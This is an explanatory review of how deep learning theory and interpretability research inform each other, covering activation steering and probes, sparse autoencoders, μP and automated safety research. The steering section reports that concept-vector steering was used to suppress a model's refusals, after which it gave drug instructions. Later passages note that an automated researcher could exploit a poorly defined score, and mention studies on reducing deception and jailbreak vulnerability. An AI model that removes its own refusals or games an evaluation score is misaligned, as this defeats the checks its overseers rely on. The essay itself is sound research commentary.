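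These theorems concern what an architecture can represent, and the counterexample that OpenAI's model found for ARC concerns a general conjecture. A compact proof instead bounds the accuracy of one trained model. It consists of a calculation and an argument that the calculation always gives a valid lower bound. AI should make the argument, which is the current bottleneck, much easier to produce. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies for one toy task, and an AI system could try many more.

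Making proofs easier to write doesn't make the second part less demanding or stop errors from compounding. If a network is accurate because thousands of small errors happen to cancel, there may be no short proof for an AI system to find. People also still have to decide what to prove. Viswanathan and colleagues worked hard to state their question precisely, and "outputs the largest number" is far easier to define than "never deceives its users".

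Hilton and colleagues have already changed their plans because of this shift. They spent about a person-year on their conjecture, which they now call a strategic mistake because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling it. They are putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for systems that are even better at solving technical problems.

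## Has the exchange produced anything useful for large models?

Both fields have produced tools that people use on large models, but few draw much on both. The best candidate for a joint product is a method for steering language models that grew out of an observation about trained weights, and sparse autoencoders are a weaker one. The most widely accepted practical success, a rule for setting learning rates, came from theory alone.

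### A pattern in trained weights

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared two tables of numbers for each layer of a trained network. If a layer multiplies its input h by the weights W, the first table is WᵀW, which records how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. The second is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

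AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(hᵢ) lists how much the network's output would change if each number in the layer's input changed slightly on example i. (The neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights instead.) The AGOP is large in the directions that matter most to the output. The team found that the two tables were close to proportional, a relationship now known as the neural feature ansatz:

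WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ

The power s is often 1/2, and a small linear network shows why. Suppose the network computes a(w · x) and has learned the function 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (3, 1) for every input, so the AGOP has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). A slight weight decay makes a and the length of w equal, at about 1.78 each, because that minimizes the sum of their squares for a given product. So w is about (1.69, 0.56), and WᵀW has the rows (2.85, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.32). Up to rounding, this is the matrix square root of the AGOP.

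In larger networks the match is only approximate. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that it is typically high, but depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact alternative. When training with weight decay λ has settled, the total gradient is zero, and multiplying it by Wᵀ gives

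WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's input. For a common class of models, the right-hand side has nearly the same form as the AGOP, which helps explain why the ansatz usually holds. But Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases where the ansatz is almost useless as a guide to the weights.

The AGOP has a practical advantage, which is that you can calculate it for any predictor with a gradient, even one with no layers. A *recursive feature machine* uses this to give feature learning to a kernel method, which predicts from similarity to known examples and normally can't learn features. It works like this:

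1. Fit the predictor, measuring the similarity of x and z by exp(−√[(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)] / L), where L sets the scale. M starts out treating all directions equally.
2. Calculate the predictor's AGOP and use it as the new M, so that directions which affected the prediction count for more.
3. Refit the predictor and repeat.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this on 120 small datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets. The average accuracy was 85.10%, compared with 83.71% for the same kernel without feature learning. The method can also grok modular addition, although it contains no neurons. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) provides some theory for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. The first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target, but its AGOP already identifies all the relevant directions.

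### Steering a language model

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied recursive feature machines to the activations of language models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that involve a concept and prompts that don't. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things.
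2. Run the model on each prompt and record the last token's activations at every layer.
3. At each layer, train a recursive feature machine to tell the two sets apart. The strongest direction in its AGOP is the concept vector, c.
4. To steer the model, replace each activation h with h + εc, where ε sets the strength. A negative ε suppresses the concept.

To monitor a concept instead, they measured activations along a few such directions in each layer and trained a final predictor on the combined results.

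When the researchers added the vector for Isaac Newton, Llama-3.1-8B described Cam Newton, an American football player, as an English mathematician born in 1646. They also steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. A GPT-4o judge gave recursive feature machines the best ratings, and 14 of the 15 top-rated programs that the researchers checked by hand ran and passed their tests. One older method based on principal components produced no valid translations.

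A later version of the study, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and favourite places. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The team also weakened a model's tendency to refuse, and the model then gave instructions for using cocaine. The team couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

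The monitoring scores look impressive next to GPT-4o, which judged the same texts from a prompt. These are accuracies for detecting hallucinations, or in the last row for sorting questions by the kind of hallucination they tend to cause, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Best with a recursive feature machine | Best with only linear or logistic probes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
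| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 46.2% |

Simpler probes also beat GPT-4o by a wide margin wherever the method does, so most of the gain comes from reading the activations rather than from this particular method. The gap between the first two columns is small, and the last two tests have margins of error of about 4 to 6 points. Plain linear regression scored highest among the methods that used activations to detect toxic messages.

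### Do you need the recursive feature machine?

Later comparisons make its advantage look smaller still. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six language models and six datasets. The paper's own method is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, tuned separately for each layer and concept. At the best layer it averaged 86.64%, compared with 86.37% for a newer version of the recursive feature machine. Averaged over all layers, the two were practically tied. The logistic probe also trained faster, and its direction changed less when the researchers left out a fifth of the data. Without tuning, it scored about three points lower, so a weak baseline can easily make the more complicated method look better than it is.

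Seemingly minor choices, such as which token's activations to use, can matter more for steering than the algorithm that finds the directions. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. With the original choice of token, 49.3% of them were steerable. The most striking case was fears, where taking activations from a different formatting token near the end of the prompt raised the success rate from 10.3% to 74.5%. Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token at each layer by its attention to the words that introduced the concept, and used that attention to grade how strongly each prompt expressed the concept. Together these changes raised the overall rate to about 95%. Choosing tokens this way improved the other direction-finding methods by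 a similar amount, although recursive feature machines still did best overall.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, come from the group that developed the method, and their results are mixed. They compared a fixed steering strength with one that a small learned formula adjusts for each token. Averaged over four models and 11 tasks, the success rates were roughly:

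| Source of the direction | Fixed strength | Adjusted strength |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 66% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 76% |
| Difference between the two sets' averages | 67% | 76% |
| Random | 29% | 62% |

With a fixed steering strength, logistic regression did slightly better than the recursive feature machine on all four models. With an adjusted strength, the recursive feature machine led on three and tied on the fourth. The last row shows that a random direction can steer a model fairly well if the strength is chosen well enough, so successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept. Monitoring is a better test, because the recursive feature machine's directions detected concepts with 93 to 97% accuracy on average across layers, compared with 66 to 68% for random directions.

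This work combines an algorithm from theorists with the idea, from interpretability researchers, that concepts are directions you can read and change. But its success is little evidence that the original theory is right. A recursive feature machine is a separate predictor trained on recorded activations, and using it doesn't require looking at the language model's weights. The steering would therefore work just as well if the neural feature ansatz were false for Llama.

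The theory also doesn't explain the most surprising result, which is that a direction that separates English from Chinese can make a model translate between them. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the two languages are trivial to tell apart, since their characters are different, and that there is no obvious reason why the same direction should produce translation. They call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. Theorists could help, perhaps by working out which kinds of training data make the direction that detects a concept coincide with the one that steers the model toward it.

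### Sparse autoencoders

The superposition model gave researchers a reason to build sparse autoencoders. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of weights. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and when they amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

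Tests on practical tasks have been less encouraging. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the experiment behind its move away from autoencoder research. Classifiers had to spot harmful requests, including kinds they hadn't seen in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder item couldn't fit even the training set. A combination of about 20 could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. On *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark for steering by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

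These tests favour probes, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Radhakrishnan compares searching through unlabelled features to fishing for one species with a big net, and the new method to using the right bait. The best remaining argument for autoencoders is that an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned can't choose in advance which concept to look for.

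By late 2026, sparse autoencoders were one option among several. Barez and colleagues' survey covers newer relatives, such as transcoders and crosscoders, and lists many failures, including duplicated features and features that change from one training run to the next. Some Anthropic researchers had gone back to studying neurons. These failures don't refute the superposition model, which explains why features might overlap, but an autoencoder may still not find the features a safety team needs.

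### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before they train a model, and a rate that suits a small model is often wrong for a large one. They can't afford to try ten rates on a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, lets them find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP from the Tensor Programs framework for infinitely wide networks.

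The main rule follows from a short calculation. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small its gradient is. These moves tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If the inputs are of size 1,

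change in the neuron's sum ≈ n × η

With 256 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26. With 8,192 inputs it changes the sum by about 8.2, which swamps whatever the neuron was computing. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the change back to 0.26. The same reasoning, applied to each type of layer, gives different rules:

- In hidden layers, the learning rate is proportional to 1/n, and the starting weights have a typical size of 1/√n.
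- In the output layer, the learning rate is also proportional to 1/n, but the starting weights shrink faster, as 1/n.
- For the vectors that represent input tokens, the learning rate stays the same, because making the network wider doesn't increase the number of inputs there.

Every layer then learns at about the same speed at any width, and a wider network more closely approximates the same infinitely wide network. The best base learning rate therefore hardly changes with width.

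In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues reported tuning a model with 40 million weights and using its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the large model's training run. They also tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. This version of BERT-large beat the published results for BERT-large, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

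*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, and some people would say the only one. A reader replied that μP is "just solving for" values that keep the activations stable, and doubted that it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. The author agreed that μP doesn't matter much for safety, but said it is evidence against the view that theory never produces anything useful.

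Practitioners can follow the rule without the theory, and most of the rule can be derived from a toy network, as above. An engineer could also measure the best learning rate at several widths and extrapolate. But each type of layer needs its own scaling for both the starting weights and the learning rate, and theory narrowed down the many combinations to try. μP built on earlier work at Google Brain on how signals grow or fade as they pass through untrained layers, but interpretability played no part in it. Simon and colleagues list this kind of transfer among theory's practical successes, but concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

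### Tracing behaviour to training data

The neural tangent kernel has had a second life in data attribution, which estimates how each training example affected a model's behaviour. Training on example i moves the weights a short way against the gradient of its loss, ∇ℓᵢ. The loss on some other text x therefore falls by about

η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓᵢ

If the learning rate is 0.01 and the dot product of the loss gradients for a training example and a test example is 5, a training step on the first lowers the loss on the second by about 0.05. If the dot product is negative, the step raises the test loss. The TracIn method adds up these effects over snapshots saved during training. The dot product is the tangent kernel computed with gradients of losses instead of outputs.

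Another method, TRAK, treats the trained network as if it were lazy, meaning that its output depends linearly on small changes to its weights. TRAK can then estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the network. Each gradient has one entry per weight, so TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve their dot products.

The lazy approximation is poor for a whole training run, but it is more reasonable for estimating the effect of removing one example from a large dataset, which usually changes the weights only a little. It is less trustworthy for large groups of examples, or for examples that helped to set off an abrupt change. Researchers can also look for the training data behind a mechanism instead of an output, as in the study that traced the samples behind induction heads. This is a more promising combination of the two fields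 than attribution alone, because an interpretability researcher can identify the part of the network that matters before anyone searches for the data that produced it.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws probably influence more spending than anything else discussed here, since laboratories use them to decide how to divide computing power between larger models and more data. Engineers fit a curve to small training runs and extend it to large ones. Superposition may explain part of the curve, but the method works without any explanation of the exponent.

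A scaling law usually predicts diminishing returns. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to (computing power)^−0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power then removes about 11% of what is left, so if computing power grows by a steady percentage each year, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

If the loss of a company's models started to fall faster instead, the scaling laws could still be right about the runs they described. A fitted curve predicts what more computing power will achieve if engineers keep training in much the same way, but not when someone will find a better architecture, better data or a better optimiser, any of which can move the whole curve. A faster fall could also come from a sudden increase in spending. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how much computing power went into each model and how the training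 methods had changed.

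## How strong is the case for closer collaboration?

Theorists and interpretability researchers have built most of their practical tools separately, so the case for closer collaboration depends on what they could do for each other in future. Simon and colleagues argue that theorists would give interpretability firmer foundations, and that interpretability researchers would give theorists better things to explain.

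### What each field could give the other

Simon and colleagues want theorists to state precisely the working assumptions of interpretability, such as linearity and sparsity, and to derive those that hold from the data and the training process.

One of the open problems listed by Simon and colleagues shows how this might work. Many theorists believe that training favours simple functions, but they don't know which measure of simplicity is right. The open problem asks whether sparse features and circuits are what you get when training minimises the right measure. Whether a network ends up sparse depends heavily on the measure. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal, and the output needs their weights to add up to 1. If training minimises the number of connections, it uses one neuron with a weight of 1. If it minimises the sum of the squared weights, it uses all 100 neurons with a weight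 of 0.01 each, because this cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01. Ablating a single neuron could wipe out the signal in the sparse network but would hardly affect the other.

Theorists could also explain how mechanisms develop, which is the point of Naomi Saphra's comparison between training and evolution. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution". A whale's small hip bones look strange until you know that its ancestors walked. Networks have similarly puzzling features, such as the temporary attention to odd distances that Edelman and colleagues' theory predicts. Someone who analyzed a network at that stage could spend a long time looking for the purpose of this pattern, which is only a by-product of training.

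That is a good example of what Saphra has in mind. But while evolution applies to every species, theorists have explained the origins of only a handful of mechanisms, nearly all in small networks.

A theory could also help researchers work out when a finding about one model should apply to another. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks develop more similar representations as they get larger and better, even between language models and vision models. If so, researchers could learn something about many networks by studying one carefully. But Simon and colleagues also cite work from 2026 showing that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured. Theorists would have to work out which measure matters for mechanisms before anyone could rely on the result.

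In return, interpretability researchers offer theorists phenomena to explain and more realistic data. Simon and colleagues admit that much of classical theory used highly simplified data, which left a gap between its predictions and practice. Interpretability researchers study what networks learn from a particular task or from real text, so they are more likely to notice which regularities in the data matter. The record is better in this direction, since induction heads, the waves in modular addition and the circle of months all prompted theorists to derive what others had already found.

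### Other calls for foundations

Many interpretability researchers have asked for this kind of help. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of about 30 people from companies, universities and non-profits, list as an open problem that current ways of splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations. By their demanding standard, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They also want to predict which capabilities will arise during training, which researchers can't do by studying only finished networks.

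*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum post written by early 2023, argues for a slower approach because reliable interpretability of large models may need much more general mathematics than exists. Experienced researchers would need many years to develop it, and would often have to follow their mathematical taste instead of working on small versions of the final problem. The post compares this work to algebraic topology, in which students spend a long time on tedious details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle, before they can say anything about complicated high-dimensional shapes.

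Another forum proposal from around that time, for a "science of deep learning", was more empirical. Its goal was to predict a model's capabilities from its architecture, data and training before testing it, much as a nuclear physicist can estimate the size of an explosion without setting one off. Another part of the proposal was for someone to read the academic literature full time and work out what each result implies for safety. That would connect the fields with relatively little effort, because most of the technical work is already in the papers.

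Statisticians want to contribute too. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review from May 2026, compare finding a circuit to selecting a few relevant variables from a huge number of candidates, which statisticians have studied for decades. They propose three kinds of work:

- *Measures of quality.* Researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. Maleki and colleagues suggest a counterpart to the R² of regression. For example, if a model's scores have a variance of 4 across a set of prompts and the errors of the circuit's predictions have a variance of 1, the circuit explains 75% of the variance.
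- *Automatic discovery.* Statistical methods for inferring networks of interacting variables could use recorded activations and ablations to work out which components affect which.
- *Protection against chance findings.* If a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons for a link to some concept at the usual 5% level, about 1,840 will pass even if none has any real link. Statisticians have standard corrections for this.

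These requests differ a lot in how much new theory they need. A statistician who knows nothing about gradient descent could already correct for multiple tests, but predicting capabilities before training would require much of the theory that Simon and colleagues hope to build.

### Lawrence Chan's review and second thoughts

Lawrence Chan co-wrote the papers on modular addition, compact proofs and computation in superposition, so hostility to mathematics is unlikely to explain Chan's sceptical review of Simon and colleagues' paper. Chan thought theorists had used learning mechanics mainly to explain things people already knew, and that this had produced little except more theory. Chan thought the clearest exception, the rule for transferring learning rates, didn't really need the theory. In a later comment, Chan argued that the simple models of superposition had been more productive than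 all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses sparse autoencoders in production.

Chan's other complaint matters more for collaboration. Learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithm any particular network has learned, so even if it succeeds, it wouldn't be enough on its own to audit a model.

Simon and colleagues accept that they are far from a theory of large language models, but argue that "local theories" of small pieces, such as hyperparameters or optimisers, can be useful without a theory of the whole. They also expect basic concepts to help people ask better applied questions, as knowing about atoms did in the rest of science. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds this research, Simon said that it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but that without atomic physics it would be impossible to explain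 why neurons fire.

That argument fairly defends a division of labour, but it doesn't prove that interpretability researchers need deep learning theory now. William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century without any atomic theory. Interpretability researchers can likewise discover a lot by dissecting trained networks. They need a theory of training mainly for questions that dissection can't answer, such as why a mechanism formed or whether it will form again in the next model.

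Three days after the review, Chan partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had associated infinitely wide networks mostly with the neural tangent kernel, and regarded Greg Yang's work on networks that do learn features as the achievement of one brilliant person. After rereading the literature, Chan realised that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain. A tradition in which people build on each other's results and make correct predictions is better evidence of future progress than the work of a single genius. Chan used to suggest computation in superposition or singular learning theory to newcomers who like mathematics, but now plans to recommend this tradition first.

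But Chan still thinks theorists are far from explaining why large networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn. Progress on the last question would help interpretability researchers most. The retraction is therefore stronger evidence that theory can make progress than that interpretability will benefit.

### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

One reader of Chan's review drew a different lesson. This reader found deep learning theory fairly impressive, and thought that if such sophisticated work on the learning process explains so little about the best language models, the important complexity may be in the data. Anyone can see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out in advance from the three tasks' loss functions alone.

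Chan answered that the learner must matter too, since a rock can't generalise however much data it gets. Chan also asked why a theory of data should be more useful in practice than the theory of learning had been. Simon and colleagues say both theories are necessary and count the study of data as part of learning mechanics.

The research on feature geometry supports the case for closer collaboration. Text statistics predict that the months will form a circle, so a theory that ignored the data would miss the most important cause. But in Prieto and colleagues' networks, the arrangement of the same features depended on the network's width, which the data alone can't explain.

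If the reader is right about where the complexity is, theorists have more reason to work with interpretability researchers. Nobody can list all the regularities in human language, but researchers can look inside a trained network to see which ones it has learned to use. They still have to check that the structure they find comes from training and not just from the input.

### Is mathematics too slow?

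*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* raises an objection to its own proposal: finding the right statements and proving them takes so long that engineering practice changes in the meantime. It adds that researchers make informal observations much faster than mathematicians can turn them into theorems, so mathematicians may end up only adding rigour to what others have already discovered.

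The post replies that good mathematics often starts this way and later becomes useful in ways nobody planned. Physicists, for example, came to rely on the theory of Lie groups, which describes continuous symmetries, partly because pure mathematicians had developed it for their own reasons. But the post concedes that nature, which physics describes, may suit mathematics better than a trained network does. It also calls the idea a "long timelines game", meaning that it can be useful only if very powerful AI is a long way off. People who expect such systems within a few years can accept the rest of the post and still choose work that could be useful sooner.

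A commenter on the post doubted that the field needed new mathematics and thought the main problem was that nobody had connected the many existing theories of neural networks. Connecting them would take much less time than founding a new branch of mathematics, and it would require people from different fields to talk to each other.

The objection is weaker against learning mechanics than against a programme of proofs, because Simon and colleagues want accurate average-case predictions, which researchers can test by training a network. Karkada and colleagues, for example, could test their theory of word2vec before its derivation was fully rigorous. AI systems have also made proving much faster in 2026, so the main cause of delay is now the other half of the work the post describes, finding the right statement to prove.

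### Do useful results need foundations?

Pragmatic interpretability researchers might say they don't need any of this, since they can edit a model's activations and measure the effect without a theory of training.

Interpretability researchers can make progress on many tasks without theoretical foundations, and waiting for them would be a mistake. But Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows how a lack of theory can hold research back, since the team couldn't tell what its gains in accuracy meant. A theorem about when an autoencoder recovers the right features, with conditions that someone could check on a real model, might have saved the team some time. So far, theorists have proved theorems about recovery only under conditions that are hard to verify.

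Statistics is probably more useful to pragmatic researchers than learning theory at the moment. If even a random direction can steer a model fairly well, researchers need good controls and an honest count of the directions they tried. Maleki and colleagues worry that many findings in the field come from small sets of examples or qualitative judgements, which makes it easy to pick the cases that fit. Researchers can fix this without taking a side on whether full understanding is possible.

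Another commenter on the mathematical theory post worried that a good theory of interpretability would probably include a good theory of deep learning, which companies could use to build more powerful models. The concern is reasonable, since Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance for the same computing power among the benefits they expect, and the best-known success of theory so far helps companies train large models more cheaply. Work on how to define a feature, or on when two circuits count as the same, carries less of this risk, so people who want collaboration for the sake of safety have some reason to start there.

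### Will AI understand itself first?

The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems will soon do this research better than people can. Simon and colleagues give three replies. First, theory is already useful, so work done now can have an impact soon. Second, AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and in isolation, so human experts will stay involved as progress speeds up. Third, people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust those systems to police themselves, and oversight is easier with a theory that people can understand.

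Two results from 2026 have tested the second reply. OpenAI's models produced both the theorem about attention heads and the counterexample to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture. People chose the question in both cases but did not have to do most of the proving.

Automated researchers have also done well on practical safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents' best methods reduced all ten and largely preserved the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.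 Starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

Anthropic had already tried automated researchers on another problem, training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between training on the weaker model's labels and training on the correct ones.

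This is strong evidence against the idea that AI needs expert guidance at every step. But in both studies the agents could repeatedly test their ideas against a score, and interpretability has no agreed score. Someone would have to define the quality of an explanation before an automated researcher could maximise it, and the researcher could easily learn to exploit a bad definition.

Automated research therefore makes some joint work more urgent and some less. Theorists and interpretability researchers can help most by agreeing on definitions, finding tests that a false explanation would fail, and building small networks whose true mechanism is known, all of which AI systems could then use. It makes less sense for a human team to spend two years proving a theorem that a model might prove in a day.

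The third reply holds up best because it doesn't depend on who does the research. Even if an AI system produces the theory, somebody has to decide whether to trust it. But there may be ways to get assurance without much human understanding. The Alignment Research Center expects algorithms, not people, to read its explanations. In his talk *Neural network interpretability*, Max Tegmark (2026) discussed AI systems that would export the algorithms they have learned into formally verified code, which people could run instead of the network. He called this the ultimate challenge for interpretability. Nobody has done it for a large language model, and people would still have to specify what the code should do.

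### What keeps the fields apart

Even people who want to collaborate run into practical problems. One is that theorists mostly read conference papers and journals, while a good deal of interpretability research appears on blogs and forums. In April 2026, PrincInt held *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* (2026), a five-day workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for researchers in physics, computer science, neuroscience and AI safety. Many of the participants didn't know about important safety research that had appeared only on forums or come from small organisations.

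Terminology also causes confusion, even within theory. "Mean-field theory" refers to two lines of research on wide networks. One is about how two-layer networks train, and the other is about how signals pass through deep networks before training. Chan had read about the first, assumed it was the only one, and missed the second for years. "Feature" is a worse case because theorists and interpretability researchers both use the word constantly and may not notice that they mean different things by it.

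Incentives also favour work other than collaboration. According to the proposal for a science of deep learning, reviewers ask for large tables of benchmark scores, so researchers have good reason to improve a model's performance but little reason to find out why it improved. A joint project also risks satisfying neither field, since theorists may find the mathematics too easy and interpretability researchers may find the network too small.

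Limited access is another obstacle. Maleki and colleagues note that the experiments behind scaling laws are extremely expensive, which keeps most researchers from studying these laws systematically. In the Imbue interview, Simon described large teams inside the leading companies that study how each hyperparameter should change with scale. Outsiders see little of that work. Studying how a mechanism forms also requires many snapshots from a single training run, which companies rarely release for their best models. Academics therefore rely on a few open models with published snapshots, such as Pythia and OLMo.

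### New institutions and meetings

Theory has recently gained a large source of funding. In August 2025 the Simons Foundation launched a collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who co-wrote the papers on deep linear networks. It can receive up to $2 million a year for four years, or about $118,000 a year for each of its 17 members if shared equally, with a possible extension of three more years. The members include Yann LeCun, who argued in 2017 that theory usually follows engineering. The collaboration plans to study how data, training and architecture together produce abilities such as reasoning, which overlaps with the aims of interpretability, but its members are mainly physicists and learning theorists.

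Simon and colleagues' group began more informally. Simon and Kunin brought together young researchers from several universities who were working on similar questions, and most of them spent a week comparing ideas at a cabin in the Berkshires, in Massachusetts. They hadn't planned to write a paper, but they published one in April 2026, along with a website that lists open problems and has a forum for discussing them.

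Several meetings in 2026 brought the two fields closer together. In February, EnCORE (2026), an institute at UC San Diego, held a workshop on interpretability, including its theoretical foundations. ICLR's *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning* (2026) promoted controlled experiments as a complement to theorems, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht had asked for in 2017. At PrincInt's workshop in April, Simon presented learning mechanics and Kunin presented the theory of how networks learn modular addition. Some talks were only about physics or only about interpretability, but several combined them, and many participants said afterwards that they wanted to collaborate or change direction. PrincInt planned another workshop in Europe or Britain for the autumn, with fewer talks and more time for discussion.

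The most ambitious of these meetings was *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a workshop held from 31 August to 4 September at IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA. The organisers were Been Kim of Google DeepMind, the statistician Marina Meila, Alexander Oldenziel of the funder Coefficient Giving, and the mathematician Terence Tao. The announced speakers included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Dmitry Vaintrob of PrincInt, and Elias Bareinboim, an expert on causal inference. In *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability* (2026), Gitta Kutyniok asked which properties an explanation should have and whether a computer can verify them. Tao closed the week with *Reflections on the workshop* (2026).

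Interpretability also has large meetings of its own now. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the field's workshop at NeurIPS in 2025. They designed the next one, for ICML 2026, around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Researchers in a field this size can stay busy with internal arguments, so contact with theorists won't happen by itself. A broader workshop, *Scientific Understanding of Foundation Models* (2026), scheduled for 9 October, invited speakers on theory, experimental methods and the evaluation of large models.

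The *Learning Mechanics DeCal* (2026), a student-run course at Berkeley, teaches some material from both fields. Much of its reading comes from Simon and colleagues' paper. Most of its lectures cover theory, including deep linear networks, the neural tangent kernel and the edge of stability, but one covers what features language models learn and where those features come from.
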